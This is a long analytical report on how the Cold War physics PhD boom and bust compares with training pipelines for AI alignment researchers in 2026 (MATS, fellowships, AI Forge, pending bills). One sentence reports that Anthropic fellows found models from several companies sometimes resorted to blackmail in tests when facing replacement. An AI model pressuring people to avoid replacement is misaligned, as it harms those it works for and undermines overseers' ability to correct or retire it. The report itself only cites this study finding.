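The ratios make the job market look worse than it was. Strassenburg directed manpower studies at the American Institute of Physics, which ran the register. He warned that PhDs who would once have found jobs in other ways were signing up, while employers who used to rely on the register could now fill their posts without it.

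The job market had still worsened sharply. In a small sample of new PhDs, those who tried for university jobs averaged 1.4 offers if they finished in 1967 and 0.8 if they finished in 1969. For industry jobs, the average fell from 1.3 to 0.7.

Meanwhile, students who had started years earlier kept finishing. Universities awarded about as many physics doctorates from 1969 to 1973 as in the previous nine years, according to a paper by the MIT physicist Lee Grodzins in the American Physical Society's *Conference on Tradition and Change in Physics Graduate Education* (1975). By Kaiser's count, the annual number of physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen 47 percent by 1980. The number fell 42 percent in mathematics, 39 percent in history and 31 percent in chemistry. The total for all fields fell only 8 percent, to 31,019, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics,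 so doctorates in some other fields must have grown.

*Physics manpower* (1980), Alpher, Fiske and Porter's summary of a study for the American Physical Society, put the fall in physics nearer 40 percent. Counts of physics doctorates could differ by up to a tenth, depending on whether departments or individual graduates reported them.

### Why demand fell so far

Physics lost several kinds of support within a few years. Auditors at the Defense Department began to doubt that basic research on campuses had been worth the money, and students protesting the Vietnam War wanted the department off campus. In the early 1970s, better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy led to large cuts in federal spending on defense and education. Universities could also see that there would soon be too few young people to fill the classrooms they had built.

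The end of draft deferments, which Kaiser also lists as a cause, can't explain why jobs disappeared. In Strassenburg's figures, the share of new physics graduates who planned to go to graduate school fell from 55 percent in 1967 to 44 percent in 1968. Those who didn't go would have started looking for research jobs in the early 1970s at the earliest, so their absence eased the glut.

Research funding mostly stopped growing before it fell, but openings for new PhDs fell much more. H. Richard Crane, a physicist whose comment ran beside Strassenburg's article, explained why. Between 15,000 and 16,000 PhD physicists were working, and universities had been hiring quickly to keep up with growing budgets.

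Suppose 15,500 physicists are working, their number grows by 8 percent a year, and 1 percent of them die or retire each year. Employers then need 1,240 people for growth and 155 as replacements, or about 1,400 in all, which is close to the number of new PhDs in 1970. If growth stops, employers need only the 155 replacements, so openings fall by almost 90 percent even though nobody has lost a job.

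Crane argued that a young field can't rely on retirements to create openings, because so few of its members retire. Hiring did drop, though real openings did not fall by 90 percent. By Grodzins's count, physics departments hired between 1,100 and 1,200 new faculty members in the fall of 1968 and about half as many in the fall of 1973, and the total number of physics faculty hardly changed between 1967 and 1974.

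### What became of the physicists

Few physicists were unemployed for long. Physics Today reported that a 1971 NSF survey found 3.9 percent of them out of work, up from 2.3 percent a year earlier. The rate was only 1.8 percent for physicists with doctorates, according to the magazine's *NSF, NRC and AIP report on job problems* (1972), although new PhDs were having more trouble than others.

Those rates do not show how many people took jobs they did not want. Crane thought that about half the new PhDs of 1970 had found stopgap work or jobs that did not use their training. Official figures for engineers, which Science for the People's *Engineering Unemployment* reprinted to attack them, have a similar problem. Between 1969 and 1971 the number of employed engineers fell by 57,000, while the number of unemployed engineers rose by 24,000 at most. The rest must have retired, changed occupation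 or stopped looking.

Many new physicists waited in temporary research posts. In a survey sent out in December 1969, Strassenburg found that 47 percent of the PhDs of 1969 were in postdoctoral positions, compared with 28 percent of the PhDs of 1967. He suspected that departments were keeping their own graduates on until they found other jobs. Some of the gap arose because the 1967 graduates had already had two years to move on from a postdoctoral job.

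By 1973 about 14,600 physics PhDs worked in physics and more than 6,000 worked outside it. Of those outside, 45 percent were in engineering, 10 percent in the biosciences and 6 percent in computing, according to Grodzins. Nearly 1,000 had left science, and only about 300 physics PhDs were unemployed. Some of the moves were just changes of label. A survey of nuclear physicists at first found that 11 percent had left physics, but the figure more than doubled when Grodzins counted reactor physicists and medical physicists as having left.

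Alpher and colleagues estimated that about 10,000 physics PhDs left the field in the decade to 1980, and that about as many were working in physics in 1980 as in 1970. The American Physical Society followed up two groups who had hoped for academic careers.

| | Junior faculty who left 17 leading departments, 1962–75 | People in postdoctoral posts in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 273 | About 61 percent of more than 1,400 |
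| Year of survey | 1976 | 1977 |
| In academic jobs | Just over half, in the United States | Half, but only half of those seemed to be on track for tenure |
| Left physics | 12 percent | 10 to 15 percent |
| Would recommend physics to others | 60 percent | Less than half |

More than 80 percent of the former junior faculty were satisfied with the professional challenge of their new jobs. The postdocs were less happy, and 30 percent of them said they would choose another field if they could start again. Both surveys probably make things look somewhat better than they were, because people who had left science were harder to trace and had less reason to fill in a long questionnaire about physics.

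Some physicists looked for work abroad. Europhysics News (1971) reported that Western European institutes were getting many more applications from the United States, possibly the start of a reverse brain drain.

Professors seem to have made the adjustment harder. In September 1969, representatives of companies that hired physicists met at the American Institute of Physics, and all agreed that graduate supervisors taught students to look down on applied research. Employers have an interest in saying this, but more than 40 percent of the former postdocs also recalled advisers who disparaged work outside universities.

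The change was still visible in 2001, when 45 percent of the physicists who had earned doctorates between 1971 and 1975 worked in industry and 31 percent in universities and colleges (Mulvey 2009). Among those who had finished by 1970, the shares were 37 and 44 percent. The comparison is slightly skewed because professors often retire late, so they were probably overrepresented among the older physicists still working in 2001.

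If the Cold War programs aimed to produce a large stock of technically trained people, the country kept most of the people it had paid to train. The programs did less well at keeping people in research. Basic research was the main activity of 28 percent of the physicists who stayed in physics and only 13 percent of those who left.

### The cobweb model

The cobweb model is a standard economic model of how a labor market can swing between shortage and glut. Students choose a field based on current salaries, but they graduate years later. When a field is short of people, pay rises and many students enter. They all graduate at about the same time, pay falls, and fewer students enter after them. The model is named for the pattern that pay and the number of workers trace on a graph. Richard Freeman, the economist who later studied the NSF fellowships, applied it to engineers in *A Cobweb Model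 of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976).

An invented example shows how it works. Suppose the number of new graduates that employers want is

jobs = 2,360 − 100 × *w*

where *w* is the starting salary in thousands of dollars. The same salary determines how many people graduate one cohort later:

graduates = 80 × *w* − 160

If 800 students graduate, employers compete for them until the salary reaches $15,600, the level at which they want to hire exactly 800 people. The high salary attracts 1,088 students, and when they graduate, employers will hire them all only if the salary falls to $12,720.

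| Cohort | Graduates | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | $15,600 |
| 2 | 1,088 | $12,720 |
| 3 | 858 | $15,020 |
| 4 | 1,042 | $13,180 |
| 5 | 894 | $14,660 |
| Eventually | 960 | $14,000 |

Each swing is 80 percent as large as the one before, because a $1,000 change in salary shifts the number of students by 80 and the number of jobs by 100. If it shifted the number of students by more than the number of jobs, the swings would grow.

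The model also describes what happens after a shock like the one in 1968. Suppose the market has settled at 960 graduates, and employers then want 360 fewer people at every salary. The 960 already in training graduate anyway, and pay drops to $10,400. The low pay discourages new students, so only 672 people graduate in the next cohort, which is a shortage because the market could now support 800.

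Real students may not be so shortsighted. Ryoo and Rosen studied the market for engineers for a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000). They estimated how entry responded to pay under different assumptions about what students expect, and concluded that students look ahead and that fewer enter when engineering schools are already full. This foresight makes the swings milder than in the simple cobweb model.

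The United States began admitting more skilled workers on temporary visas in 1990. According to a National Academies appendix, employers have since been able to change the number of engineers within about a year, so job market cycles are faster and pay moves less.

Looking ahead is harder for students choosing a doctorate, because the training is longer and they can easily overrate their own chances of success. Research grants complicate this further, because a student may be responding to an offer of an assistantship rather than to salaries.

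The timing of the swings in physics does not fit the simple model very well. If students decide about six years before they finish, peaks should come about twelve years apart, but physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and 1994. A 23-year gap would fit only if students committed to physics in high school. Defense spending explains the second rise more simply, since it grew under President Reagan in the 1980s and enrollments followed.

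### Lasting shortages and speculative bubbles

Economists at the RAND Corporation were already studying the supposed shortage of scientists in the 1950s. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to misjudge the future. *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) works out the mathematics.

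A shortage normally ends because employers raise pay until they fill their posts. But raising pay takes time, and if demand keeps growing, employers may never catch up. Suppose salaries affect supply and demand as in the cobweb example, except that supply adjusts at once. If demand grows by 90 jobs a year and every 100 vacancies raise the salary by $100 a year, the shortage grows until it reaches 500 vacancies. The salary then rises by $500 a year, which removes 50 jobs and brings in 40 more people each year, offsetting the 90 new jobs. If employers reacted twice as fast, the lasting shortage would be 250 vacancies, but pay would still rise by $500 a year.

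This could explain why employers complained of shortages throughout the 1950s. But in 1957 the economists Blank and Stigler found no evidence of a shortage, according to Salzman (2023) in *STEM Education and Workforce Policy*. The Arrow and Capron account also can't explain a glut by itself, since it implies that vacancies gradually disappear when demand stops growing.

Kaiser compares the episode to a speculative bubble and puts much of the blame on hype about Soviet graduates. He argues that once political conditions changed, physics could only decline.

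Telling these accounts apart would require yearly figures for starting salaries, vacancies and new students, both in physics and in a similar field that had no publicity about shortages. If the cobweb model is right, student numbers should follow starting salaries even when the news does not change. If Arrow and Capron are right, vacancies and pay should rise together for years and level off when demand does. If Kaiser is right, students should respond to alarms and new funding even when salaries alone would not attract more of them.

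The available evidence on whether falling pay first put students off is mixed. *A parting look at the National Register* (Barisch, 1971) reports that the median salary of physicists and astronomers rose by $1,900 between 1968 and 1970, to $15,900, while unemployment among them doubled. The rise in pay counts against that explanation, but most of it only kept up with inflation. The median also covers everyone in the field, while the cobweb model depends on what new graduates earn.

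History is a useful comparison because nobody had called for more historians to win the Cold War. At the American Historical Association's meeting in the early 1970s, 2,481 applicants competed for 188 jobs, about thirteen for each. Doctorates in history then fell almost as steeply as those in physics. Kaiser calls the growth of history a side effect of the physics bubble, since universities expanded in every subject. A simpler explanation is that both fields depended on universities continuing to grow.

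The sudden end of growth probably explains most of the crash. The bubble more convincingly explains why so few people had prepared for it. In 1964 a report predicted that physics would face a crisis by 1970 because there would be too few graduates. Optica's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts* notes that a crisis did come by then, but it was a shortage of jobs.

### The record of forecasts

The NSF and the Sloan Foundation asked the National Research Council to review how people forecast the job market for scientists with doctorates. The council's committee concluded in 2000 that, after almost fifty years of attempts, "accurate forecasts have not been produced".

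The most damaging failed forecast came from the NSF. In 1986 its director and colleagues began warning of a coming shortage, and the agency projected that the country would be short 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. Kaiser points out that the agency's study looked only at supply. In the 1950s, the NSF had been skeptical of claims about a manpower shortage.

According to the committee, the agency had failed to foresee a recession that cut state and federal budgets, the end of the Cold War, and a new law that let older professors put off retirement. The forecast also came from a gap model, which projects supply and demand separately and subtracts one from the other.

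In the cobweb example, suppose employers start to want 360 more people at every salary. A gap model assumes the salary stays at $14,000 and predicts a shortage of 360 graduates. In fact the salary would eventually rise to $16,000, which would attract 160 more graduates and lead employers to hire 200 fewer than they would want at $14,000. The National Academies' *Summary and Recommendations*, the last chapter of the same review, makes the fair point that gap models measure how much a market has to adjust, and that economists who dismiss them often assume without checking that the adjustment is quick.

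The mistake hurt young people who had entered graduate school expecting plenty of jobs. Congress held angry hearings, and the NSF closed the division that had made the projections. The number of physics doctorates fell again, by 26 percent between its 1990s peak and 2002.

Kaiser writes that the second bust brought "double-digit unemployment" among scientists and mathematicians with doctorates. That can't be right for the group as a whole, because the National Science Foundation (NSF) reported that only 1.5 percent of people with American doctorates in science and engineering were unemployed in April 1995. He may have had in mind new PhDs in particular fields. Wilkinson, an NSF analyst, pointed out, as Crane had in 1970, that a low unemployment rate does not mean people are doing the work they chose.

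Some forecasts were right. Grodzins warned in the early 1970s that physics faced lean years, and it did. In the late 1990s the American Physical Society's *How Many Physicists are Enough?* projected that physics doctorates would fall by more than a quarter over six years, which was roughly right. The number of graduates is fairly easy to predict a few years ahead, because most of them are already in graduate school. It is harder to predict how many jobs they will find, because that depends on budgets and wars.

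In 1980, Alpher and colleagues left students' response to the job market out of their forecast, because research funding could change unpredictably several times before that response had any effect. The National Research Council went further and advised the NSF not to issue official forecasts at all. The NSF has a conflict of interest, since its own budget may grow when people fear a shortage of scientists.

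### Whether the cycle has to repeat

In *Falling Behind?* (2014), the demographer Michael Teitelbaum counted five rounds since the Second World War in which alarm about a shortage led to a boom in funding and training, and then to a bust. He argued that the alarms usually had little support in evidence about pay or jobs, and that employers and universities that stood to gain helped to spread them.

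The years after Sputnik fit the pattern, but the bust did not hurt everyone who went into science because of Sputnik. A student who started a doctorate in 1959 would have finished around 1965, when jobs were plentiful. The people who suffered most had started in the mid-1960s, when the alarm had faded but the enlarged departments were still recruiting.

Salzman, who also doubts that the country lacks scientists, reports that in recent years a third to a half more people have graduated in science and engineering each year than employers have hired into those occupations. Only about a third of workers with such degrees work in those fields. These numbers are hard to interpret because, as his own article shows, official statistics count a biology graduate who becomes a doctor as having left science, though few people would call that a waste of a biology degree.

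People who see real shortages reply that such totals hide what happens in particular fields. Even the National Research Council's committee, which sharply criticized forecasts, thought that too few scientists could harm the economy and that employers sometimes have to accept weaker candidates. It also reported that only a third of people in computing jobs had a degree in the subject. Employers may not have been able to find enough computer science graduates, or they may not have needed them, since more than half of those graduates took other kinds of work.

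In 1980, theorists made up about a third of new physics PhDs but only a sixth of physicists working outside universities, and they had great trouble finding jobs. So many students had avoided nuclear physics that the number of doctorates awarded in it each year had fallen to 40 percent of its peak, and employers reported a shortage of experimental nuclear physicists. Alpher and colleagues expected physics as a whole to have about as many openings as new PhDs within a few years.

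## How AI alignment and oversight researchers are trained in 2026

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and AI oversight research covers monitoring, testing and auditing those systems. People who do either usually call the whole field AI safety. Alignment is a much smaller field than physics was in 1970, when about 15,000 people with physics doctorates were working in physics and jobs were disappearing. Much of the training in alignment happens outside universities, and most newcomers prepare through short courses and fellowships that private donors pay for.

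### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022. For the new count, the author searched for organizations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many staff at each worked on safety.

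This count probably misses a lot of people. The list has 30 technical researchers at Google DeepMind, but a commenter thought its safety team had more than 40. A researcher at a Berkeley center listed at 10 estimated that it had about 18. Academics who work on safety problems in an ordinary computer science department don't appear unless their group calls itself a safety group, and the list includes few Chinese institutes. The list also overcounts in places. A member of a Cambridge center listed at 25 thought that perhaps only a quarter of its work belonged in the count.

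No better count for 2026 seems to exist. In April 2026, people who run training programs wrote that the field had a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, but they did not explain how they had counted. If the number of technical staff had kept growing at 21 percent a year, its average rate since 2010, it would be only about 730. The few thousand may include students, part-time researchers and current fellows.

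### Courses, groups and doctorates

A newcomer often starts with an online reading course, such as those run by the nonprofit BlueDot, or with a university student group. People who want to do technical research may then attend a bootcamp such as ARENA, where they learn to build and experiment with AI models, or join SPAR, which pairs them with a mentor for a remote project. After that they apply for a full-time fellowship lasting several months.

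Many people skip some of these steps. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships traced in one analysis, only 12 percent had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand, and 11 percent did another afterward.

Student groups seem to matter a good deal. In 2023 the field's largest private funder surveyed 329 people who worked on AI and other catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked to name the four biggest influences on their careers, 25 percent mentioned a university group, the most common answer. But the funder was asking about programs it had paid for, and it did not survey people who had attended a group and then gone into another field.

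More than twenty research fellowships now exist. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish one that year, and found that many programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. An applicant's overall chances are better than that rate suggests, because the same people apply to several programs. If everyone applied to six programs that each accepted 3 percent, up to 18 percent would get a place somewhere. Many programs still take fewer people than they have room for, perhaps because reviewers with thousands of applications and little time for each miss good candidates.

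Some people do a doctorate instead of a fellowship, or after one. The University of Virginia's School of Data Science announced in *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* that the company Mace AI is paying for a doctoral student to work on safety and interpretability, or finding out how an AI system arrives at its outputs. A student who started in 2026 and took five or six years would finish in 2031 or 2032. Many people in the field think that is too late, which is partly why the shorter fellowships are popular.

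### Inside one fellowship

The best-known fellowship is MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Stanford students started it, and it is now a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from independent research groups. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, and the first autumn cohort finished on 4 December.

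For the cohort that begins in January 2027, MATS is offering twelve weeks of research with a mentor, $6,400 a month, and free housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical projects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on compute (rented computer time to run and train AI models). Over three months, compute could cost $48,000, two and a half times the fellow's $19,200 in pay. Fellows can then apply to stay another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, for a total of up to about 15 months, and more than 80 percent of those who apply get the extension.

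The selection for summer 2026 appears in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the program's application data.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 24% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 67% |

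AI language models did the first screen and graded the applications that passed it. For experimental research, the track with the most applicants, the grade was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The program then multiplied the research score by 0.85 for applicants whose experience was in a neighboring area and by 0.60 for those whose experience was in a distant one. At 0.60, a chemist's score of 80 out of 100 for research skills becomes 48, which lowers the total by 16 points. Direct experience may well predict who will do good work in twelve weeks. But MATS also advertises for people whom traditional routes overlook, and the formula makes it harder for them to reach a mentor.

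Another 63 people were good enough for mentors to rank but ended up on the waiting list. If MATS followed their careers and those of the 126, the 63 could serve as a comparison group, as honorable mentions did in studies of the NSF's fellowships.

### What becomes of the fellows

MATS now reports on its website that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It gave an earlier figure of about 80 percent in its advertisement for the summer 2026 cohort. The newer figure includes people who finished in 2025 and had less time to find work, so the drop may not mean that the job market has worsened.

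Part of the earlier evidence came from a 2024 MATS survey, which 72 alumni answered, or 46 percent of those asked. Of the 72, 78 percent were working on alignment, but only 49 percent had jobs in it. Because fewer than half responded, the share of all those asked working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others were, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

These figures measure whether people stayed, and nobody has good evidence on whether MATS added them to the field. A person who beats 2,000 other applicants has probably already done some research and might have found a job without the fellowship. MATS reports that when 123 alumni were asked in 2025 what they had gained, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Better skills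 add to the field, but a stronger résumé or a reference may only help one person get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, although employers also benefit if they make fewer bad hires.

In the tally of nine fellowships, about 80 percent of alumni also appeared to have stayed in the field, but the person who made the tally judged each profile by eye and recommended treating the result as rough. About 30 of the 647 alumni had gone to work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some people in the field would consider this a loss, or even harmful, because these alumni may be making AI systems more powerful.

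Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs its own fellowship. According to Anthropic, fellows in one project found that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests when they faced replacement. More than 80 percent of the first cohort wrote papers, and more than 40 percent later joined Anthropic full-time. The program also let the company watch these people work for several months before hiring them.

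Probably fewer than 80 percent of the fellows finishing in 2026 will stay in the field. An 80 percent rate would add 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year, and the 2025 count found only 1,100 in the whole field. Some fellows will be counted twice because they do two programs, and the shorter and remote programs probably place fewer people than MATS does. The field may also be much larger than the count suggests. Even so, many of this year's fellows will probably have to look for other work.

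### Why supervisors are scarce

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organizations had money for more staff but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organizations that can't spare anyone to train new hires look for people who need little training. They also rely heavily on references from researchers they know, because a bad hire would take up scarce supervision time.

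BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar findings from a separate set of interviews. Employers wanted people who could lead work independently and contribute immediately. Both organizations train people for the field, and employers in general say they want experienced staff, so the interviews alone would be fairly weak evidence of a shortage.

MATS has about five mentors for every six fellows. At that ratio, 2,250 fellows a year would need almost 1,900 mentor positions, but the 2025 count found 1,100 people in the entire field, many of them too junior to supervise anyone. A mentor can take fellows in more than one cohort a year, and some take several fellows at once. Even so, the other programs must be giving their fellows less supervision than MATS does, or using less experienced mentors.

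Cautious hiring could also prolong the shortage. Suppose a field has 200 supervisors, each able to train two juniors at a time, and a junior takes three years to become a supervisor. If organizations fill all 400 places and everyone stays, the field has 600 supervisors after three years. If they fill only 100 because they are waiting for better candidates, it has 300. Holding back may still be sensible for each organization, since a junior it trains can leave for a competitor.

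One remedy is to separate research from management. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) recommends hiring research managers, who keep projects on track and coach the people doing them. A good manager needs some familiarity with the research but doesn't have to be a great researcher, so the job could suit someone who has managed projects in another industry. Few people in the field want the job, because most came to do research. MATS already gives every fellow a research manager as well as a mentor.

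The field could also bring in experienced people from outside, but this seems to be difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 professionals who had worked for an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy and other fields, and reports that they found entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Most of the fellowships select for research skills, which a lawyer or a head of operations may not have.

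### Why demand for juniors may fall

Employers do not seem to be short of junior researchers. Recruiters in the field say that a research opening often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while an opening for a program manager or a similar role may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five suitable ones. Only about seven fellowships train people for program management and similar roles, and they were expected to produce around 300 fellows in 2026.

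The managers MATS interviewed also expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years. AI agents can now write whole features of a program, and senior engineers get much more out of them than junior engineers do. Senior engineers notice when the code is badly designed and tell the agent what to fix, while junior engineers often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. The managers therefore expected judgment to become more valuable, including research taste, the ability to pick a promising question and keep the project to a sensible size.

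At the time of the interviews, most technical organizations still preferred people who could run experiments quickly on an existing line of research. Most expected that within two years they would place more value on people who could start new lines of research, because AI would do more of the daily experimental work.

Hiring managers' forecasts deserve some doubt, given the record of such forecasts for physicists. MATS published similar interviews in 2024, and the interviewer later told a reader that nobody had formally checked how well they had held up. He thought the types of researcher they described were still about right but that demand was shifting between them. The prediction about juniors is still plausible, because AI systems have already taken over much of the coding.

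Employers disagree about how long a fellowship should last. Some told MATS that three months is too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well with close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Separate programs could satisfy both requests, because a short trial helps employers choose among people who are already good, while a longer fellowship gives people time to become good.

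Besides researchers, the leading AI companies need engineers to build safety measures into products without making the models less useful. Fellowships don't prepare people very well for this work. It takes years of industry experience and knowledge of the company's own systems, so the companies mostly move existing staff into these jobs.

### Public money for research

MATS depends on foundation funding. In 2025, the field's largest private funder gave more than $150 million to bring people into work on AI and other catastrophic risks, which included events and careers advice as well as training. Governments mostly pay for research projects, and people learn by working on them.

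The largest new American effort is AI Forge, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, and the NSF announced on 1 June 2026. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), universities will propose projects on 15 research challenges in interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to deliberate attack. The agencies chose the challenges with companies and national security officials and will revise them every six months. They want a stronger exchange of talent between universities, companies and government, but training is not the main purpose. NSF's *AI Forge* describes the program as a way to help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster.

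Universities can spend the money on students, however. In the first round, each project could receive up to $1.5 million for 12 months, including professors' pay, student stipends and tuition, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which handles the applications. Computing is paid for separately. If a student costs $100,000 a year, a project that spends a third of its $1.5 million on students would support five, and ten such projects would support fifty. But a professor can't use a one-year award to promise a doctoral student five years of support. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part.

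In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating universities and no active projects, so it is too early to say how many students the program will train. AI Forge comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 rather than from its own statute, so a later administration could end it without a vote in Congress.

The British government's AI Security Institute launched a comparable fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It began with about £15 million from the government and partners such as Anthropic, and offered outside researchers grants of up to £1 million. It focuses more directly on alignment than AI Forge does, but it too trains people only if grant recipients hire them.

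### Bills about AI education

The NSF AI Education Act of 2026, U.S. Senate's *S. 3957* (2026), would mostly train people to use AI rather than train researchers. Senators Jerry Moran and Maria Cantwell introduced it on 2 March. It would fund undergraduate and graduate scholarships, which Moran's *Sens. Moran, Cantwell Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster AI Education* describes as focused on using AI in farming, education and advanced manufacturing. The bill would also support guidance for schoolteachers and AI centers at community colleges, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Moran Introduce Bill to Boost AI Education*. In June 2026, AIP's bill tracker, *NSF AI Education Act of 2026*, showed no action on the bill since its introduction.

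A House bill with almost the same name, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act of 2025*, would pay for scholarships and training for students, teachers and workers. The LIFT AI Act, which would fund lessons about AI in schools, had got further, passing the full committee by June, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026).

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the same committee also approved a bill to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing office, in law and authorize money for it. The bill could create permanent jobs for oversight researchers, though it would not train anyone directly. The 2025 count listed about ten people at the center and 75 at its British counterpart.

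| Measure | Status in mid-2026 | Whom it trains |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge (US) | Running, without a law of its own | Researchers, if projects hire students |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Running | Researchers, if grant holders hire them |
| CyberAICorps scholarships (US) | Running | Cybersecurity and AI staff |
| NSF AI Education Act (US) | Proposed in both chambers | Mostly users of AI |
| LIFT AI Act (US) | Proposed, passed in committee | School pupils and teachers |
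| Bill for the AI testing center (US) | Proposed, passed in committee | Nobody directly |

CyberAICorps extends an older program that pays for students' cybersecurity degrees in return for a period of government work. The NSF has made its first awards under the new name. The program was not designed to produce alignment researchers, but some of its graduates may protect or test AI systems, which is useful oversight work.

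## Which Cold War mechanisms could work for AI alignment training

After 1957, a fellowship or loan added a researcher only if the student needed the money, a supervisor had room, and a job was available when the training ended. Alignment research in late 2026 has far more applicants than supervisors or jobs, so the Cold War mechanisms that mainly attracted students are less useful for it than the ones that added supervisors and jobs.

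### Alarm about a rival

Alarm over Soviet science persuaded Congress to approve spending it had refused for ten years. The count of Soviet graduates was misleading, but that hardly mattered for fundraising because almost any trained scientist seemed useful against the Soviet Union.

Alignment is harder to fund this way, because fear that China will overtake the United States in AI is a reason to build more capable AI faster. A Congress acting on that fear will mostly pay to train people who build and use AI, as most of the AI education bills before it in 2026 would do.

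Alarm about AI itself fits better. The most urgent version so far came in November 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The biggest reason for the forecast was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

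People who distrust this kind of urgency can point to two earlier races that rested on mistakes. Manhattan Project scientists thought they were racing Nazi Germany to build the first atomic bomb, but Hitler's government had decided against a crash program in 1942. In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. A 1961 estimate put the number at four, compared with about forty American ones. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "countering an illusory threat". Both mistakes sped up the building of dangerous weapons, and secrecy made them harder to correct.

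A training program that politicians promote as part of a race with China could repeat this error. The surplus physicists of 1970 did little harm, but surplus AI researchers could speed up AI development even if China was not racing.

The 2027 forecast has a secrecy problem too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said was to protect information that could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind an estimate that led several forecasters to revise their predictions. They are still better off than the public was in 1960, because METR saw the evidence, stated its own uncertainty and described what was missing.

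One can accept this warning and still want to use the alarm, since the 1958 Act helped many students despite a bad number. But someone who trains for a narrow specialty because of a forecast has more to lose if it is wrong than a student who borrowed money for a college degree they could use anywhere.

Alarm could probably raise money for alignment quickly, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how many people to train or in what subjects. The Cold War record on the second point is consistent enough to justify high confidence.

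### Fellowships and stipends

Most people who narrowly missed an NSF fellowship could still study science with other support. An alignment fellowship provides a mentor, computing and introductions to employers as well as a stipend. Without these, many rejected applicants will presumably take ordinary software jobs, though others will apply to one of the twenty or so other programs. On balance, alignment fellowships are more likely to add people to the field than the NSF's were.

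Fellowships and internships have changed some AI safety researchers' careers. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal collected the career stories of people she thinks are doing valuable work. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder. Marius Hobbhahn, who paused a doctorate to attend the MATS fellowship, told her that Apollo Research, which he started to test AI systems for deception, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, nearly took a job in finance but spent a year on AI safety internships instead. Bergal acknowledges that she picked these people because they had succeeded, so their stories don't show how often a program changes a career.

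The case for paying fellows more is weaker. MATS offered its autumn 2026 cohort a stipend of $5,000 a month and up to $8,000 a month for computing. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it has raised these to $6,400 and up to $16,000. If its applicants respond as the NSF's did when stipends rose, the 28 percent higher stipend should bring 22 to 28 percent more applicants.

MATS does not need them. In an online discussion, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a member of its staff wrote that the program accepted 33 percent of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3 percent in the summer of 2025. (The second figure is about 7 percent if one counts only people who finished the application.)

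For 120 fellows over three months, the higher stipend costs about $500,000 and the extra computing up to $2.9 million. At the autumn rates, that $3.4 million would pay for stipends and computing for about 87 more fellows. But those fellows would also need housing and roughly 70 more mentors. Unless MATS can find the mentors, it may do better to spend the money on computing, so that its existing fellows can run larger experiments. Higher pay mostly helps if it attracts mid-career people who can't live on a student's income.

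Fellowships that provide a mentor and computing resources probably increase the number of alignment researchers, but we can be only moderately confident until someone tracks the careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

### Loans

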